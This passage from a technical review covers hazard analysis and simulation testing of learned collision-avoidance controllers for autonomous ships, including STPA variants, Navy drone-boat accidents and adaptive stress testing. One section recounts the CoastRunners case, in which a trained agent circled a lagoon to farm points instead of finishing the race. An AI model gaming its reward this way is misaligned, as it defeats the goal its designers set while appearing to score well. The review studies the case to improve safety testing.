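In both methods, analysts usually examine a ship in operation. By then, the developers of a learned controller have already made many of the decisions that determine how it behaves. Qi and colleagues surveyed how researchers had used STPA on systems with learned components. They found 144 papers and kept the 31 that combined STPA with learned components. Road vehicles were the most common subject, and five of the papers concerned autonomous ships. Only two of the 31 covered the development process as well as operation. Only four used the analysis to produce test cases, although STPA's requirements are well suited to testing.

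Qi and colleagues propose an extension, DeepSTPA, that adds control loops for each stage of development and for the layers inside the network. It also treats the developers as controllers, whose decisions can be unsafe control actions. In a case study of a car's automatic emergency braking, trained by reinforcement learning, these actions include designing an incomplete reward function and choosing a wrong training setting. Qi and colleagues also list faults inside the network, such as a filter so coarse that it discards useful detail from the input. They then trace causes and write requirements for the developers.

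DeepSTPA could improve the analysis of the crossing by including the controller's training. The reward that Cui and colleagues used does not favour an early turn over a late one that just avoids the other ship. Analysts using ordinary STPA would record "turns too late" but might not examine the training. Using DeepSTPA, they would also record that the developers had not rewarded keeping a safe distance, which the developers could correct before the ship sailed.

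The evidence that DeepSTPA works better is weak, though. Qi and colleagues compared their analysis with an earlier STPA of emergency braking and rated their own method as identifying hazards and causes "comprehensively" and STPA as doing so "partially". They acknowledge that this is unsurprising, since modelling more control actions produces more entries, and that the extra work takes more time. They did not check whether the additional entries predicted failures of the braking system. Some of the resulting requirements, such as augmenting the training data or replaying past experience, are general training advice that a team could follow in full and still have a policy that turns too late.

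Researchers from the same group had earlier adapted HAZOP, the hazard and operability study that grew out of Imperial Chemical Industries' questions about flow in pipes. In their method, HILLS, analysts apply guidewords at three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned component and the inside of the network. They then link problems across these levels, for example by tracing a hazard at sea to a flaw in the training data. The researchers illustrated how to make these links with a case study of an autonomous underwater vehicle, but did not measure how many real failures the method would catch. DeepSTPA's other case study was object detection on an underwater vehicle, so neither method has a published case study of a policy that chooses a ship's manoeuvres in traffic.

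### The Navy's drone-boat accidents

Two accidents during US Navy tests in 2025 allow a comparison with real events. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a harbour in California. According to Reuters, the uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy confirmed to DefenseScoop that an uncrewed vehicle under tow had overturned a support boat. According to an account quoted on the blog Isegoria, apparently of the same accident, the crews had set the engines to neutral and were not supposed to enable the autonomy software until the boats were well out to sea.

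In July, during a different test, one uncrewed boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another uncrewed boat struck the stalled boat's starboard side, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), the moving boat approached at high speed while the other was adrift.

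A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. This is a single anonymous account, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. It is unclear from these reports whether a learned controller was steering either boat, so the accidents are evidence about autonomous boats in general.

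In STPA, the June accident fits the type "given" because some controller applied thrust while the boat was under tow. The July event fits "withheld" because the moving boat's controller failed to stop or turn with a stationary boat ahead. A second "withheld" entry may apply to the people running the test, since they might have ordered the other boats to stop as soon as one stalled. The reported communication breakdowns would be loss scenarios, and RBAT's guideword "not followed/rejected" explicitly covers corrupted communication.

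None of the four rows for the crossing would have covered the June accident, because all of them concern a ship already under way. The analysts would have needed to include towing as a phase of the operation and to question whether the autonomy software was really off, instead of simply treating the rule against using it in harbour as a safeguard. RBAT could help with both because it requires analysts to list phases and record assumptions.

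The comparison is biased toward STPA, however, because the right row is easy to find once the accident has happened. The Department of Defense's FMEA procedure already has analysts consider what would happen if a part started too early, so a careful team could have found the June hazard with FMEA too. It is unclear from the reports what hazard analysis, if any, was done before the tests, so analysts may have missed these hazards, or someone may have known about them and not acted.

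A published investigation could settle such questions. In October 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board issued its findings on a 2024 collision in which a motor yacht ran over an uncrewed research boat on Lake Erie. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) reports six recommendations for making uncrewed boats easier to notice and safer to operate. The public accounts of the Navy's accidents contain nothing comparable. The Navy has kept using one of the types of vessel involved in those accidents, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports on the craft's first live-fire exercise.

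### How much depends on the analysts

Critics of STPA object that its results depend on the analyst and that nobody can show that a list of unsafe control actions is complete. The table for the crossing, for example, has an entry for every type but omits a ten-degree turn to starboard, which would leave only about 250 metres between the ships even if own ship made it immediately. Leveson and her co-author John Thomas regard the four types as complete, according to Qi and colleagues, and the small turn does fit under "given". But a complete set of types does not ensure that the analyst will think of every unsafe action within them. RBAT's "too much/too little" would probably have prompted the analyst to consider the small turn.

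RBAT also relies on judgement. Its users decide whether each safeguard qualifies, often before the ship is built. Hoem and Kvinnesland report that analysing safeguards was the hardest part of the method, both in trials and in real projects, and that DNV added a lot of guidance as a result. Analysts also have to write down their assumptions and the reason for each risk rating, so if two teams disagree, a reviewer can see where.

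Direct comparisons with FMEA only modestly support STPA. In 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply FMEA, fault trees and STPA to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. STPA led to a wider range of software safety requirements but took these inexperienced analysts longer. In 2019, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a car's forward collision avoidance system and concluded that they gave similar results. Both studies measured what analysts wrote down, which may differ from what would have prevented an accident, and neither study involved a vessel.

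These results make it hard to argue that STPA should replace FMEA. The better reason to use STPA on a learned controller is that engineers can test the requirements it produces without starting from a failure rate or a broken part. They still need to choose which encounters to test. If they describe each nearby ship by its distance, bearing, course and speed, and try only ten values of each, one ship gives 10,000 encounters and two ships give 100 million.

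## Why a learned controller has no fixed list of failure modes

A DP vessel has thousands of parts, yet engineers can list its failure modes in a worksheet, test them and put the vessel to work. They can do this because they assume that these modes are finite in number and stay the same until someone changes the equipment. They also assume that each mode has a cause they could find, such as a worn bearing, and that once a test or safeguard has dealt with it, they can move on to the next.

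A thruster comes close to meeting all these conditions, but a learned policy meets the first only technically. A computer stores each observation in a fixed number of bits, so the situations in which a policy can go wrong are finite, but there are far too many to list.

### Regions instead of modes

Suppose own ship's policy behaves like a simple rule: turn 30 degrees to starboard once the other ship is within 2,000 metres. In the standard crossing, own ship turns after 98 seconds and the ships pass about 520 metres apart, which meets the 500-metre requirement. If the westbound ship travels at 7 metres per second instead of 6, and starts a little further east so that the two are still on a collision course, the ships close faster, so the turn has less time to take effect and they pass only about 455 metres apart. The rule fails at every speed above about 6.3 metres per second, and that threshold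 would change if the ships met at a different angle.

An engineer who knew the rule could calculate the edge from the geometry. Nobody can read such a rule off the weights of a large network, so testers have to find the regions by trying encounters. Adding ten rates of turn to the earlier grid of distance, bearing, course and speed gives 100,000 encounters with one other ship. Three other ships give 10^15, before adding weather, sensor noise or a coastline.

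Fast simulators can easily run the smaller number of encounters. *JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of traffic in the Singapore Strait that can run a learned policy for about 57,000 ten-second steps per second on one high-end processor. If an encounter takes 40 steps, long enough for the ships in the standard crossing to meet and pass, the simulator could run 100,000 encounters in little more than a minute. The three-ship grid would take about 22,000 years at the same speed.

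Even that grid is coarse. Its ten bearings are 36 degrees apart, so at the starting distance of the standard crossing, neighbouring test positions are nearly 1,800 metres apart. However, testers would not need to run every case, because in many of these encounters the ships are moving apart and nothing can go wrong. They could also skip many others if they could trust a policy to treat similar encounters alike.

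Engineers rely on this kind of reasoning when they test hardware. A thruster can lose any fraction of its thrust, but they usually test the complete loss, because a vessel that holds position without the thruster will normally hold it with half the thrust. A learned policy, however, can fail an easier case after passing a harder one. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing policies trained by reinforcement learning, includes an experiment with a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. The testers took starting positions from which the policy succeeded, made them easier by reducing the pole's tilt, and found over 100 cases in which the policy then failed. This is a toy problem, and the experiment can't show how often the same thing would happen at sea. But it means that a tester who has watched a policy survive a difficult crossing can't assume it will handle milder ones.

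### When no single command is wrong

A row in a hazard analysis worksheet normally describes one event, such as a valve sticking. A policy's failure can develop over many steps, because each command moves the ship, which changes the next observation and so the next command.

The STPA table for the crossing included one such failure, in which own ship turns to starboard at once but turns back north too soon. A policy might do this if it had learned to respond mainly to the predicted passing distance, which looks safe once the ship has turned. Both commands look reasonable given the readings at the time, and the failure comes from their order and timing. Cui and colleagues' policy chooses among eighteen heading commands, which allows about 3.6 trillion possible sequences of ten commands. The policy may produce only one of them in a given encounter, but a tester can't tell which without running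 it.

This is why Pham and colleagues test their models in a closed loop, where each action determines what the model observes next. The usual alternative is to compare a predicted track with the one a real ship followed. They found that the two kinds of test can rank models differently. A model that forecast the whole track at the start stayed closer to the real tracks than a policy trained to imitate ships' crews, with an average error of about 17 metres against 23. But it reached its destination in only 53 per cent of episodes, compared with 89 per cent for the imitating policy. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasting model, which could not revise its plan along the way. Still, a tester who checked the outputs one by one against a good navigator's would have preferred the controller that reached its destination less often.

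Other ships complicate the sequence further. Pham and colleagues gave every qualifying ship in an area its own copy of the policy, so that the ships reacted to one another. Collision rates were generally higher than when the policy controlled a single ship among recorded traffic.

### A reward is a stand-in for what the designers want

A learned policy can fail without any faulty component, because training worked as intended on the wrong target. A well-known example comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course and earn points by hitting targets along the way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company's researchers trained on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its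 boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners changed which policy was best. Designers often add such rewards, called shaping rewards, because an agent learns slowly if it gets no reward until the end. They can do this safely if the agent loses for moving backwards what it earned for moving forwards, since going in a circle then gains nothing. In CoastRunners, the boat earned more points with each lap of the lagoon and lost none for returning to where it started.

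An analyst filling in a hazard worksheet would probably not have listed circling a lagoon while on fire as a failure mode. The researchers easily found the cause once they had watched the agent, so some of a policy's failures can be explained, but in this case only after the failure had happened.

Rewards for real vessels contain similar compromises. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, trained a policy in simulation for a craft two metres long. The policy earns 30 points for each metre of progress towards its goal and 200 for arriving, and loses 300 for a collision and 50 for running out of time. Leaving aside the penalties for near misses, delay and rough steering, a craft that gets 25 metres closer and then collides scores 450 points, while one that never moves scores minus 50. The designers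 need to balance progress against safety, because a craft that stays in place is useless. But this reward lets progress offset a collision, whereas a hazard analysis sets a limit that the vessel must not cross. Zhang and colleagues add a separate safety layer that corrects the policy's commands when the craft is in use.

Training a policy further on its task may not make it safer either. Pham and colleagues then trained their imitating policy with two kinds of reinforcement learning. In the four anchorage areas they tested, the share of episodes in which the ship arrived rose by 1.7 to 8.1 percentage points, but the collision rate changed by at most 1.4 points.

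### Same score, different behaviour

A second policy for own ship could ignore distance and turn 30 degrees to starboard when the TCPA falls to 236 seconds. In the standard crossing it turns at the same moment as the first policy, which waits for 2,000 metres, so no test of that crossing could distinguish the two. If the westbound ship does 9 metres per second, again on a collision course, the first policy passes it at about 360 metres and the second at about 455, so both break the 500-metre requirement. At 6.5 metres per second, only the first policy breaks it.

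Machine-learning researchers call the underlying problem underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define a training process as underspecified if it could produce many models that perform about equally well on test data like the training data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. On ordinary photographs, all 50 were right about 76 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to about 20 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of how it would rank on the pixelated ones.

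Those were classifiers, but *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for control policies. Separate training runs can earn similar rewards and still behave differently and fail in different ways. On 18 simulated control tasks, the paper's training method reduced the differences between runs by up to a factor of about a hundred. Such a method would make a second training run easier to predict from the first, but it would not make either run safe, since policies that behave alike can share the same mistake.

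Repeated training runs sometimes score very differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a policy from scratch three times with a standard method, it reached its goal in 34 per cent of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points. For three runs, a spread that wide means at least one succeeded in more than four-fifths of its episodes and at least one in fewer than a fifth. A developer would notice this and discard the bad runs, but it is harder to catch a run that scores well and fails in situations the test does not cover.

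Operators of a thousand pumps of the same model can pool their records, and each failure improves the list of failure modes for all of them. Operators of ships that carry identical copies of one trained network can do the same. But if the developers retrain the network with a different random seed, they can't assume that the old list describes the new network.

### Retraining moves the failures

Developers retrain controllers to add abilities or correct mistakes. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how much the policies of agents playing Atari games change during training. A single update changed the preferred action in roughly 10 per cent of situations. When over 50 practitioners were asked how many updates such a change would take, their median answer was 1,000. Late in training, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5 per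 cent of situations even though the score had stopped improving, so a steady score is poor evidence that a controller's behaviour has stopped changing.

The changes matter more if they turn successes into failures. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a "negative flip". In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) counted negative flips for learned planners that drive simulated cars. One planner passed 48 of 56 test scenarios. After they retrained all of its weights on new recordings, it failed 14 of those 48 and passed three of the other eight.

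The retraining method strongly affects how many scenarios a controller stops passing. Li and colleagues also froze the original network and trained only small added modules. The planner then failed 28 scenarios it had passed before and passed two it had failed. When they used the same modules but kept mixing in stored examples from earlier stages of the retraining, it lost one and gained two. A second planner lost nine of its 32 passes even with the stored examples. These are small numbers from road scenarios, but they show why testers should compare the old and new controllers case by case. The first planner's total rose from 48 passes to 49 with stored examples, and that total alone would not reveal the scenario it had started to fail.

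An updated policy also encounters situations that its predecessor never did, and it may make new mistakes there, as *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) points out for automated driving. Testers who checked only for the old failures would miss these. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) helps somewhat by choosing test cases that are difficult but solvable for a range of policies, so that a suite doesn't depend on the weaknesses of one version. Such a suite can remain useful after retraining, but it still contains only the cases somebody selected.

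### A controller that passed every episode

In *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues trained a policy that got a perfect score. They trained it for about 4,000 episodes on a simulated supply ship, in a calm sea with round obstacles and other ships moving in straight lines. The COLREGs use terms such as "substantial action" that a computer can't score directly, so the reward relied on an index of collision risk. The index combined DCPA and TCPA with the other ship's distance, its bearing and how directly it was approaching.

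They then tested the policy against one other ship in head-on encounters, crossings from starboard and crossings from port. It behaved correctly in all 100 episodes of each, but they wrote that there was "no guarantee that this behavior translates into more complex scenarios".

This caution is justified because the other ship's starting angle and course varied by no more than five degrees either way from one episode to the next. The three encounters together covered about a quarter of one per cent of all possible combinations of these two angles. Many of the remaining combinations are harmless, but they include every crossing at an unusual angle.

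Some weaknesses could not have appeared in these tests. The policy's view of its surroundings was divided into sectors, and for each sector it received the velocity of only the nearest moving ship. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that it could not tell whether a sector held more than one obstacle. This never matters with a single other ship. But if a fishing boat were nearer than a ferry in the same sector, the policy would not receive the ferry's velocity. That could matter a great deal, and 300 perfect episodes would not reveal it. The simulated sensors also reached only 1,500 metres. That may be ample for a slow model ship, but in the standard crossing own ship would first detect the other after 157 seconds, when a 30-degree turn would leave them about 390 metres apart.

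Larsen and colleagues first built the index from four risk factors, but during design they found that they had to add a fifth to discourage the ship from crossing ahead of others, a failure that the first version of the reward had not covered. *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, narrowed the problem by treating own ship as the give-way vessel in every encounter, so the duty to stand on never arose.

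Larsen and colleagues then tested the policy in harder scenes, with real terrain and recorded traffic from the Trondheim Fjord. The policy crossed the fjord, merged with two-way traffic and navigated an archipelago. They concluded that its behaviour carried over well to these scenes, but illustrated this with individual tracks and gave no success rates.

Newer studies do report success rates for crowded water, and these are much lower. Zhang and colleagues trained their policy with three to six other ships and tested it with up to ten. With ten ships and the safety layer, it succeeded in 82 per cent of 200 scenarios. Across all the tests with the layer, it complied with the COLREGs in only about 52 per cent of head-on and give-way encounters. Compliance was defined strictly and required a timely, substantial manoeuvre and a pass on a valid side. Pham and colleagues tested policies in anchorages.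 Apart from the one trained from scratch, these policies mostly reached their destinations but typically collided in 20 to 45 per cent of episodes.

These figures do not measure how much worse Larsen and colleagues' policy would have performed in traffic, because the controllers, the waters and the definitions of success all differ. Conditions were also severe, since the ten ships shared a square 32 metres across with the two-metre craft, and the recorded ships in the Singapore anchorages could not get out of the way. Even so, a perfect score in isolated encounters is a weak basis for predicting performance in traffic.

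### Older lists were incomplete too

Hand-written software also fails systematically when it meets a situation its programmers did not foresee, so an engineer could object that none of this is specific to learning. The DP industry is still adding to its lists after decades of use. A hand-written collision-avoidance program faces the same 10 to the power 15 encounters and may handle them worse. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with three to six other ships, a conventional optimising controller collided in 61 per cent of scenarios and their learned policy in about 8 per cent. The researchers were comparing their own method with a rival, and the conventional controller took about 300 milliseconds to calculate each action when the set-up required one every 100 milliseconds, so a better-tuned version might do well. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that software is safer because an engineer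 wrote its rules.

Ordinary engineering modifications can also change how a system fails. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a program trained to provoke collisions succeeded in 68 per cent of its attempts against one ship's collision-avoidance system and 19 per cent against a modified version. The method treats the system as a black box, so it does not depend on the system being learned.

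The objection is right that no list of failure modes was ever complete, and a buyer who demands a complete one for a learned controller is asking for more than any DP vessel has. But engineers can usually cope better with the gaps in the list for a conventional program. If they know that a program turns at 2,000 metres, they can calculate that it will fail above 6.3 metres per second without testing any fast ships. They can then change the threshold and work out which encounters the change will affect. Some conventional planners are too complicated for this, and a small network with few inputs may be easier to analyse than a large program. The difference is one of degree, but it is large for the networks that researchers now train to steer among other ships.

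### What analysts can still list

Much of a hazard analysis does not depend on how the controller makes its decisions, so analysts can complete those parts about as well as they ever could.

| What analysts list | Example from the crossing | Can they finish the list? | Does retraining change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | Death, injury or damage to either ship | Yes | No |
| Hazards | Own ship comes within 500 metres of another vessel | Yes, at this level of detail | No |
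| Hardware and data faults | Radar lost, AIS report frozen | Nearly, from experience with similar equipment | No, though the policy's response may change |
| Unsafe control actions | Turning too late when own ship must give way | Yes, if the commands are few and the contexts broad | Only if the commands change |
| Conditions that trigger an unsafe control action | A westbound ship faster than 6.3 metres per second | No | Yes |

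The unsafe control actions are the least obvious of these. Eighteen heading commands and STPA's four types give 72 combinations. If analysts distinguish four broad situations (giving way, standing on, meeting head-on and overtaking), they have 288, which a team could review one by one. The number is this low because each entry covers a huge range of encounters. Any policy, however it was trained, could turn too late when own ship must give way, but the encounters that cause this failure differ between policies, and nobody can list them in advance.

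Engineers can therefore close some of these rows with a safeguard even if they can't with a test. For example, an independent alarm could sound whenever the DCPA to any other ship falls below 500 metres. It would work whether the policy had misjudged the other ship's speed, its angle or something no one had thought of, provided the radar detected that ship and the operator had time to respond. To learn how often the vessel would depend on the alarm, engineers have to search for encounters the policy gets wrong.

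## Searching for failures in simulation

Researchers usually test a collision-avoidance system on a few encounters set up by hand. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 132 papers on ship navigation. Of these, 86 used simulations with one to twelve scenarios, three used a real or model boat, and 43 reported no testing. Fixed sets are still in use. For example, Patil and colleagues based their 2026 simulations on the Imazu encounters, a standard collection.

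Falsification replaces the fixed list of scenarios with an automated search for one in which the system violates a formally stated requirement. A program simulates an encounter, measures how close own ship came to a violation, and uses the result to choose the next encounter. Like HIL testing, falsification doesn't require interpreting the policy.

### Scoring a run

Engineers often write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a form of temporal logic for quantities that change over time. For the crossing, the requirement to stay 500 metres away from the other ship becomes

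always (d(t) ≥ 500)

where d(t) is the distance between the ships in metres after t seconds, and "always" covers the whole run. The robustness value says by how much the run satisfied or violated the requirement. For "always", it comes from the worst moment:

ρ = minimum over t of (d(t) − 500).

The late turn from the STPA table shows how the value changes. Own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard in every run, but the delay before the turn varies.

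| Own ship turns after | Closest distance | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 730 m | +230 |
| 51 seconds | 620 m | +120 |
| 106 seconds | 500 m | 0 |
| 160 seconds | 380 m | −120 |
| 200 seconds | 290 m | −210 |

If testers recorded only passes and failures, turning at once and turning after 100 seconds would look equally good. The robustness values, +230 and about +12, show that waiting brings own ship closer to a failure, so a search program would try longer waits next.

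Distance alone is a poor requirement, because own ship could satisfy it by turning away and never coming back. Engineers can also require own ship to "eventually" come within 100 metres of its planned route, say between 15 and 20 minutes after the start. The robustness of this requirement is its value at the best moment in that period. If own ship gets no closer than 400 metres to the route, the robustness is −300. When a run must meet both requirements, its score is the lower of the two values, so a run with +120 for distance and −300 for the route scores −300.

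### Turning the COLREGs into numbers

The COLREGs are harder to write this way because they rely on terms such as "ample time" and "readily apparent", which navigators interpret by experience. In *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025) propose formulas for eight of the rules. For "ample time", they draw a region around each ship that grows with its speed, lengthen it by a set factor, and require that the two regions never overlap. For "readily apparent", they set a minimum change of course or speed. If own ship makes several small changes, only the first counts, since the rule discourages a series of small alterations.

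The stand-on vessel's duties can be defined by the time to the closest point of approach. In one example, this vessel must hold its course and speed until the other ship is seven minutes away. It may then manoeuvre, and must do so at five minutes. The other ship should never come within two minutes.

These limits can conflict with a distance requirement. In the standard crossing, the TCPA starts at 333 seconds, so the westbound officer could manoeuvre from the start and would have to act after 33 seconds if own ship had not turned. But own ship can wait 106 seconds and still pass 500 metres away, so it could earn a positive score for distance after forcing the other ship to take emergency action. Pedersen and colleagues chose their limits for ships travelling at 14 and 16 knots and say that the values should depend on ship type and location.

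Translating the rules into formulas also loses some of a navigator's judgement. The formula for "ample time" measures separation, so an early gentle turn and a late hard one can both satisfy it. Pedersen and colleagues scored, on a scale from −1 to 1, two ways of handling an encounter in which own ship met one vessel head-on and had to stand on for another. A simple turn to starboard scored −1 on the stand-on rule because it brought own ship too close to the second vessel. When own ship made a full circle before turning to starboard, every score was positive, though a human examiner might object that the circle would puzzle both other crews. The lowest of these scores was 0.01, so a slightly larger region would probably have turned the pass into a failure.

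Pedersen and colleagues plan to adjust the numbers using AIS records, interviews with navigators and past accidents. Until values are agreed, testers should publish their thresholds with their results. They should also check whether a failure disappears when a threshold changes slightly, since such a failure may reflect the formula more than the controller.

### Estimating where the next failure will be

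In *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022), Torben and colleagues use robustness values to choose which scenarios to simulate. The testers supply a simulator, an STL requirement and a range for each scenario parameter, such as the other ship's speed. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a smooth function to a few measured points, then estimates the robustness value of scenarios they have not run. It also gives an uncertainty for each estimate, which is small near tested scenarios and grows further away.

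The program runs a simulation, updates the model, and then picks another scenario whose estimated robustness is low or very uncertain. It stops when it finds a violation or when the model predicts with enough confidence that the whole range meets the requirement. The testers get either a scenario that fails or a map of estimated robustness.

Suppose own ship again turns to starboard at 2,000 metres, but the testers don't know this rule. They vary the westbound ship's speed while keeping the two ships on a collision course. Simulations at 4 and 6 metres per second give robustness values of +175 and +18 metres. The testers assume that values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 200 metres, and that the similarity between encounters fades over a speed difference of about 2 metres per second.

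With these settings, the model estimates +106 at 5 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 35, and −34 at 9 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 185. The faster ship is the better test because the result could be very bad and the estimate is much less certain. The simulation gives −143, a clear failure. To find the speed at which failures begin, the testers can add this result to the model and continue. The model now estimates −73 at 7 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 52, so failures probably begin between 6 and 7 metres per second. The actual threshold is about 6.3.

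Three simulations were enough because own ship followed a simple rule and similar encounters had similar results. A learned policy may not behave so smoothly. After these runs, testers relying on the model would have little reason to try 5 metres per second. If the policy failed only in a narrow band around that speed, the search could miss the failure and still end with high confidence. Testers can assume that results become less alike more quickly as encounters differ, but they then need more simulations, and the number rises steeply with each extra parameter.

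Torben and colleagues tested a small high-speed vessel's collision-avoidance system, which their abstract does not describe as learned. They found failures that they considered difficult to detect by hand or brute force. A Gaussian process is a good choice when there are few parameters and the controller responds smoothly, but its confidence estimates are weaker evidence about a large neural network.

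### Training an attacker

The searches so far set up an encounter and let it run. In adaptive stress testing, a learning agent also controls disturbances during the encounter, such as the other ship's course or errors in own ship's sensors, and looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure.

Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 to test aircraft collision avoidance. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. The researchers searched for near collisions between two or three aircraft and passed the results to the developers. They used a learned attacker to test a system that was not itself learned, since ACAS X looks up its advice to pilots in tables computed in advance.

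If x₀, x₁ and so on are the disturbances at successive steps, and s₀, s₁ and so on are the states of the simulation, the agent tries to maximise

P(x₀ | s₀) × P(x₁ | s₁) × P(x₂ | s₂) × …

on the condition that the run ends in a failure. Each factor is the probability of a disturbance given the current state, according to a model that the testers supply. The agent learns through reinforcement learning. It receives a bonus for a failure and a penalty equal to the miss distance if the run ends safely. At every other step, its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances cost more.

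In the crossing, the agent might change the westbound ship's course once a minute. If the testers assume that these changes follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of five degrees, the penalty for a change of x degrees is x²/50 relative to holding course. A single swerve of 20 degrees has a penalty of 8, while two changes of 10 degrees have a total penalty of 4. The two smaller changes are about 55 times as likely as the swerve, so the agent should prefer them if both sequences caused a collision.

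The testers get a set of recorded failures ranked by likelihood. The method has no rule for deciding when they have found enough, so they normally stop after a fixed number of runs.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* also describes a version for comparing two systems, in which the agent searches for encounters where one fails and the other doesn't. The researchers used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. After retraining a ship's policy, developers could use the same method to find encounters that the old version handled but the new one gets wrong.

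### Stress tests of an autonomous ferry

In September 2022, the electric ferry milliAmpere 2 carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim during a three-week trial. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel stress-tested an earlier version of the ferry's navigation software in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*. The planner is conventional. It keeps the ferry on a fixed path, so it avoids other vessels only by changing speed. It uses a shortest-path algorithm to choose a speed of up to 1.2 metres per second.

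Every second, the agent chose a speed and heading for one or two other boats and added errors to the positions the ferry received. Vatle and colleagues treated headings close to a boat's original heading as more likely. In one version, the agent could see every vessel's position and choose the disturbances directly. In a second version, it could only choose the random seed the simulator used to generate them. This would suit a manufacturer that wants to keep its simulator confidential.

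Each version ran 50,000 simulations with fast-moving boats. The agent with full access caused 4,493 collisions (about 9 per cent of runs) and the one with restricted access caused 4,035 (about 8 per cent), so restricting access made little difference to the number of failures. These percentages are not accident rates, because the agents were trying to cause collisions. Vatle and colleagues did not compare either agent with random disturbances, so it is unclear how many collisions those would have caused.

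Some of the collisions reveal little about the planner. In one, a boat heading almost due west turned almost due south, towards the ferry, and hit it seven seconds later at 4.6 metres per second. Even at full speed, the ferry could have moved only about eight metres in that time. In a more useful case, the ferry was caught between two boats, and the planner chose to pass behind one of them, which then changed course and blocked the way. The planner updates the other vessels' positions only every four seconds, and those positions were 3.6 seconds old at impact. The developers could test whether more frequent updates would have prevented the collision.

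The search also showed that the test defined failure too broadly, because most of the first failures were boats ramming the stationary ferry. Vatle and colleagues decided that these were not failures of collision avoidance and changed the definition to count a collision only if the ferry was moving. Hjelmeland and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier study of a small passenger ferry, *Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022). The ferry's software was not responsible for most of the collisions they found at first, so they tried four versions of the search problem to find more relevant ones.

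Such corrections are reasonable, but they can hide other problems. A ferry that stops in a bad place may share the blame when another boat hits it, yet the new definition excludes such collisions. The search also could not find that the ferry might wait indefinitely for a stationary obstacle to move, because only collisions earned the bonus. The search counted a collision whenever the ferry entered a region extending at least 22.5 metres from the other boat. That region included a safety margin as well as an allowance for the size of both vessels, so some recorded collisions would have been near misses in reality.

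### Making the attacker behave like a ship

An agent that can choose a new heading every second will often steer in ways no captain would. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus and colleagues therefore have their attacker choose waypoints instead. The attacker controls two ships and can give each one up to five new waypoints on the way to its destination. It must keep both ships moving forward and loses reward for abrupt changes of direction.

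The target was a simple set of rules. When own ship detects a threat, it halves its throttle and turns to starboard by a fixed angle, but it has a known weakness in that it responds to only one ship at a time. The attacker exploited this to achieve the 68 per cent success rate mentioned earlier. The rate was measured in the same 100 traffic situations the attacker had trained on, so it does not show how well the attacker would do in new ones.

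The modification that cut this rate to 19 per cent made own ship turn to port instead of starboard. But after the attacker had trained against both versions, it caused collisions in 55 per cent of cases. Much of the earlier drop had come from using an attacker that had learned to beat a different system. A developer who retrains a policy should therefore retrain the attacker too before treating a lower failure count as an improvement. Each of these training runs took about five days on 64 processor cores.

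### Where the encounters come from

An attacker still needs a starting situation. Sitorus and colleagues created their starting situations with a traffic generator from DNV. The user specifies an encounter, such as a ship on a certain bearing at a certain time, and the program calculates starting positions, speeds and routes that produce it. This covers the standard types of encounter evenly, but someone has to choose the parameter ranges.

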